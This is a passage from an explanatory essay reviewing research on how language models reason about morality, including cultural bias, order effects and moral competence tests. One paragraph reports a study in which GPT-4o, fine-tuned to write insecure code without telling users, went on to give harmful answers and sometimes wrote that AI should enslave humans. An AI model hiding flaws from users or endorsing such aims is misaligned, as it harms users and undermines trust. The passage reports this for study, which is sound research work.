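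*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices between options with uncertain outcomes described their later actions substantially better than what the models claimed to want. Models' statements about their values may also reflect their training. In the experiments for *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude sometimes replied that, as AIs, they had no moral preferences, and had to be pressed to choose an option.

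### Reasons as well as verdicts

Minds can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and comparing only their verdicts would miss that difference. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests may therefore be inadequate for models that advise people or act on their behalf.

In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers and two colleagues directly compared the reasons that models and people give. They presented moral cases to six models, ordinary people and professional philosophers. They then assessed whether each answer identified the morally relevant facts, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a coherent judgment and recognised when information was missing. The models generally did better than ordinary people on the usual short dilemmas. But several models did significantly worse than people when the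 researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details.

A typical written dilemma leaves out almost everything that doesn't matter, which makes the morally important facts easier to notice. In life, you might get a long email about a leaking roof in which one line mentions that the tenant's baby has trouble breathing. Someone with good moral judgment would see that this line matters. Many models in 2025 were better at explaining why such a fact matters than at noticing it, which is unusual in a person. Newer models may have improved, since they are better at working through long documents.

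Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2026 that researchers should test AI systems for moral competence as well as moral performance. UAB Reporter (2026), citing the philosopher and co-author Joshua May, explains that a model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

A model can perform well on a famous dilemma by repeating what people have written about it, so the researchers want new cases in which imitation would produce the wrong answer. In one, a man provides sperm so that his son can have a child, who is therefore biologically the son's half-sibling. A model that only matched patterns might mistakenly object that this is incest. A competent model might still raise concerns about how the family will explain the arrangement to the child.

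They also propose testing models by changing one detail of a case at a time. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it's fine if you are planning a surprise party for her, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should change its answer when the party is added, but not when the day changes. By this standard, the models in Huang's experiment did badly whenever the order of the answers changed their verdict.

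A model that passed the test might still have learned from people which details matter. That wouldn't make it incompetent, because children learn this from other people too. But the test would then be poor evidence about whether a mind without human teachers would care about the same details. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

### Which people?

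Comparing models with "people" often means comparing them with Americans. Haas and colleagues want tests designed for different cultures, since moral customs vary. Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer survey questions about six moral concerns, such as care, equality, loyalty and purity. They compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people in those countries. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as Canada and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia. Asking in local languages didn't eliminate these errors.

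This test measured what models believe about other people's values, so a model could be wrong about Nigerians without holding Western values itself. People make similar mistakes. Liberals and conservatives misjudge each other in predictable ways, and people tend to think better of groups like their own. The models probably learned theirs from text written mostly in rich Western countries, and perhaps from Western raters.

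To study models' own choices, researchers have used the Moral Machine, a set of driverless-car dilemmas that millions of people around the world have answered online. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) compared models with people on nine preferences, such as sparing the young or sparing the larger group. Larger models' preferences were generally closer to people's, but many models put too much weight on particular principles.

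*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) reported that the same model also made different choices in different languages. People's choices can shift with language too. In a 2014 study by Albert Costa and colleagues, people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the dilemma in a foreign language.

### Exaggerated human morality, or another kind?

None of these studies has found a kind of moral reasoning that people lack. Where models' verdicts differ from those of most people, they mostly stay within the range of human opinion. For example, *The Greatest Good Benchmark* found that most of the 15 models it tested were unusually supportive of helping everyone equally and unusually opposed to harming one person to benefit others. We can easily understand a person with these views, though she is rare: she might give half her salary to strangers abroad but refuse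 to push someone off a footbridge to save others. This combination of views is also roughly what you would expect from training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The better evidence that models differ from people concerns how they reach their verdicts. A model's answer about euthanasia can change because "no" is listed before "yes", which would be worrying in a person. But this is a failure to apply a moral view consistently, and we wouldn't call it a different morality in a person either.

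In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. A programmer who took up careless or even dishonest work would be unlikely to start recommending slavery. One explanation is that the model had learned to play the sort of character who harms people, a type found in human stories. If so, its morality can change much faster and more completely than a person's, but the result is still recognisably human.

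These studies had little chance of finding moral concepts that differ from human ones, because they asked for answers in human terms, such as approving, opposing or preferring. Researchers could instead collect a model's judgments of thousands of varied actions and check whether it treats some of them alike for no reason that people can find. They would then have to rule out mundane explanations, such as the length of the descriptions.

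Even a thorough search of today's models would reveal little about how much a machine's morality could differ from ours. Developers train models on human text, reward them for answers that people like, and try to correct bizarre-seeming judgments before release. Because these models are selected for agreeing with us, they are a poor test of Bostrom's claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.
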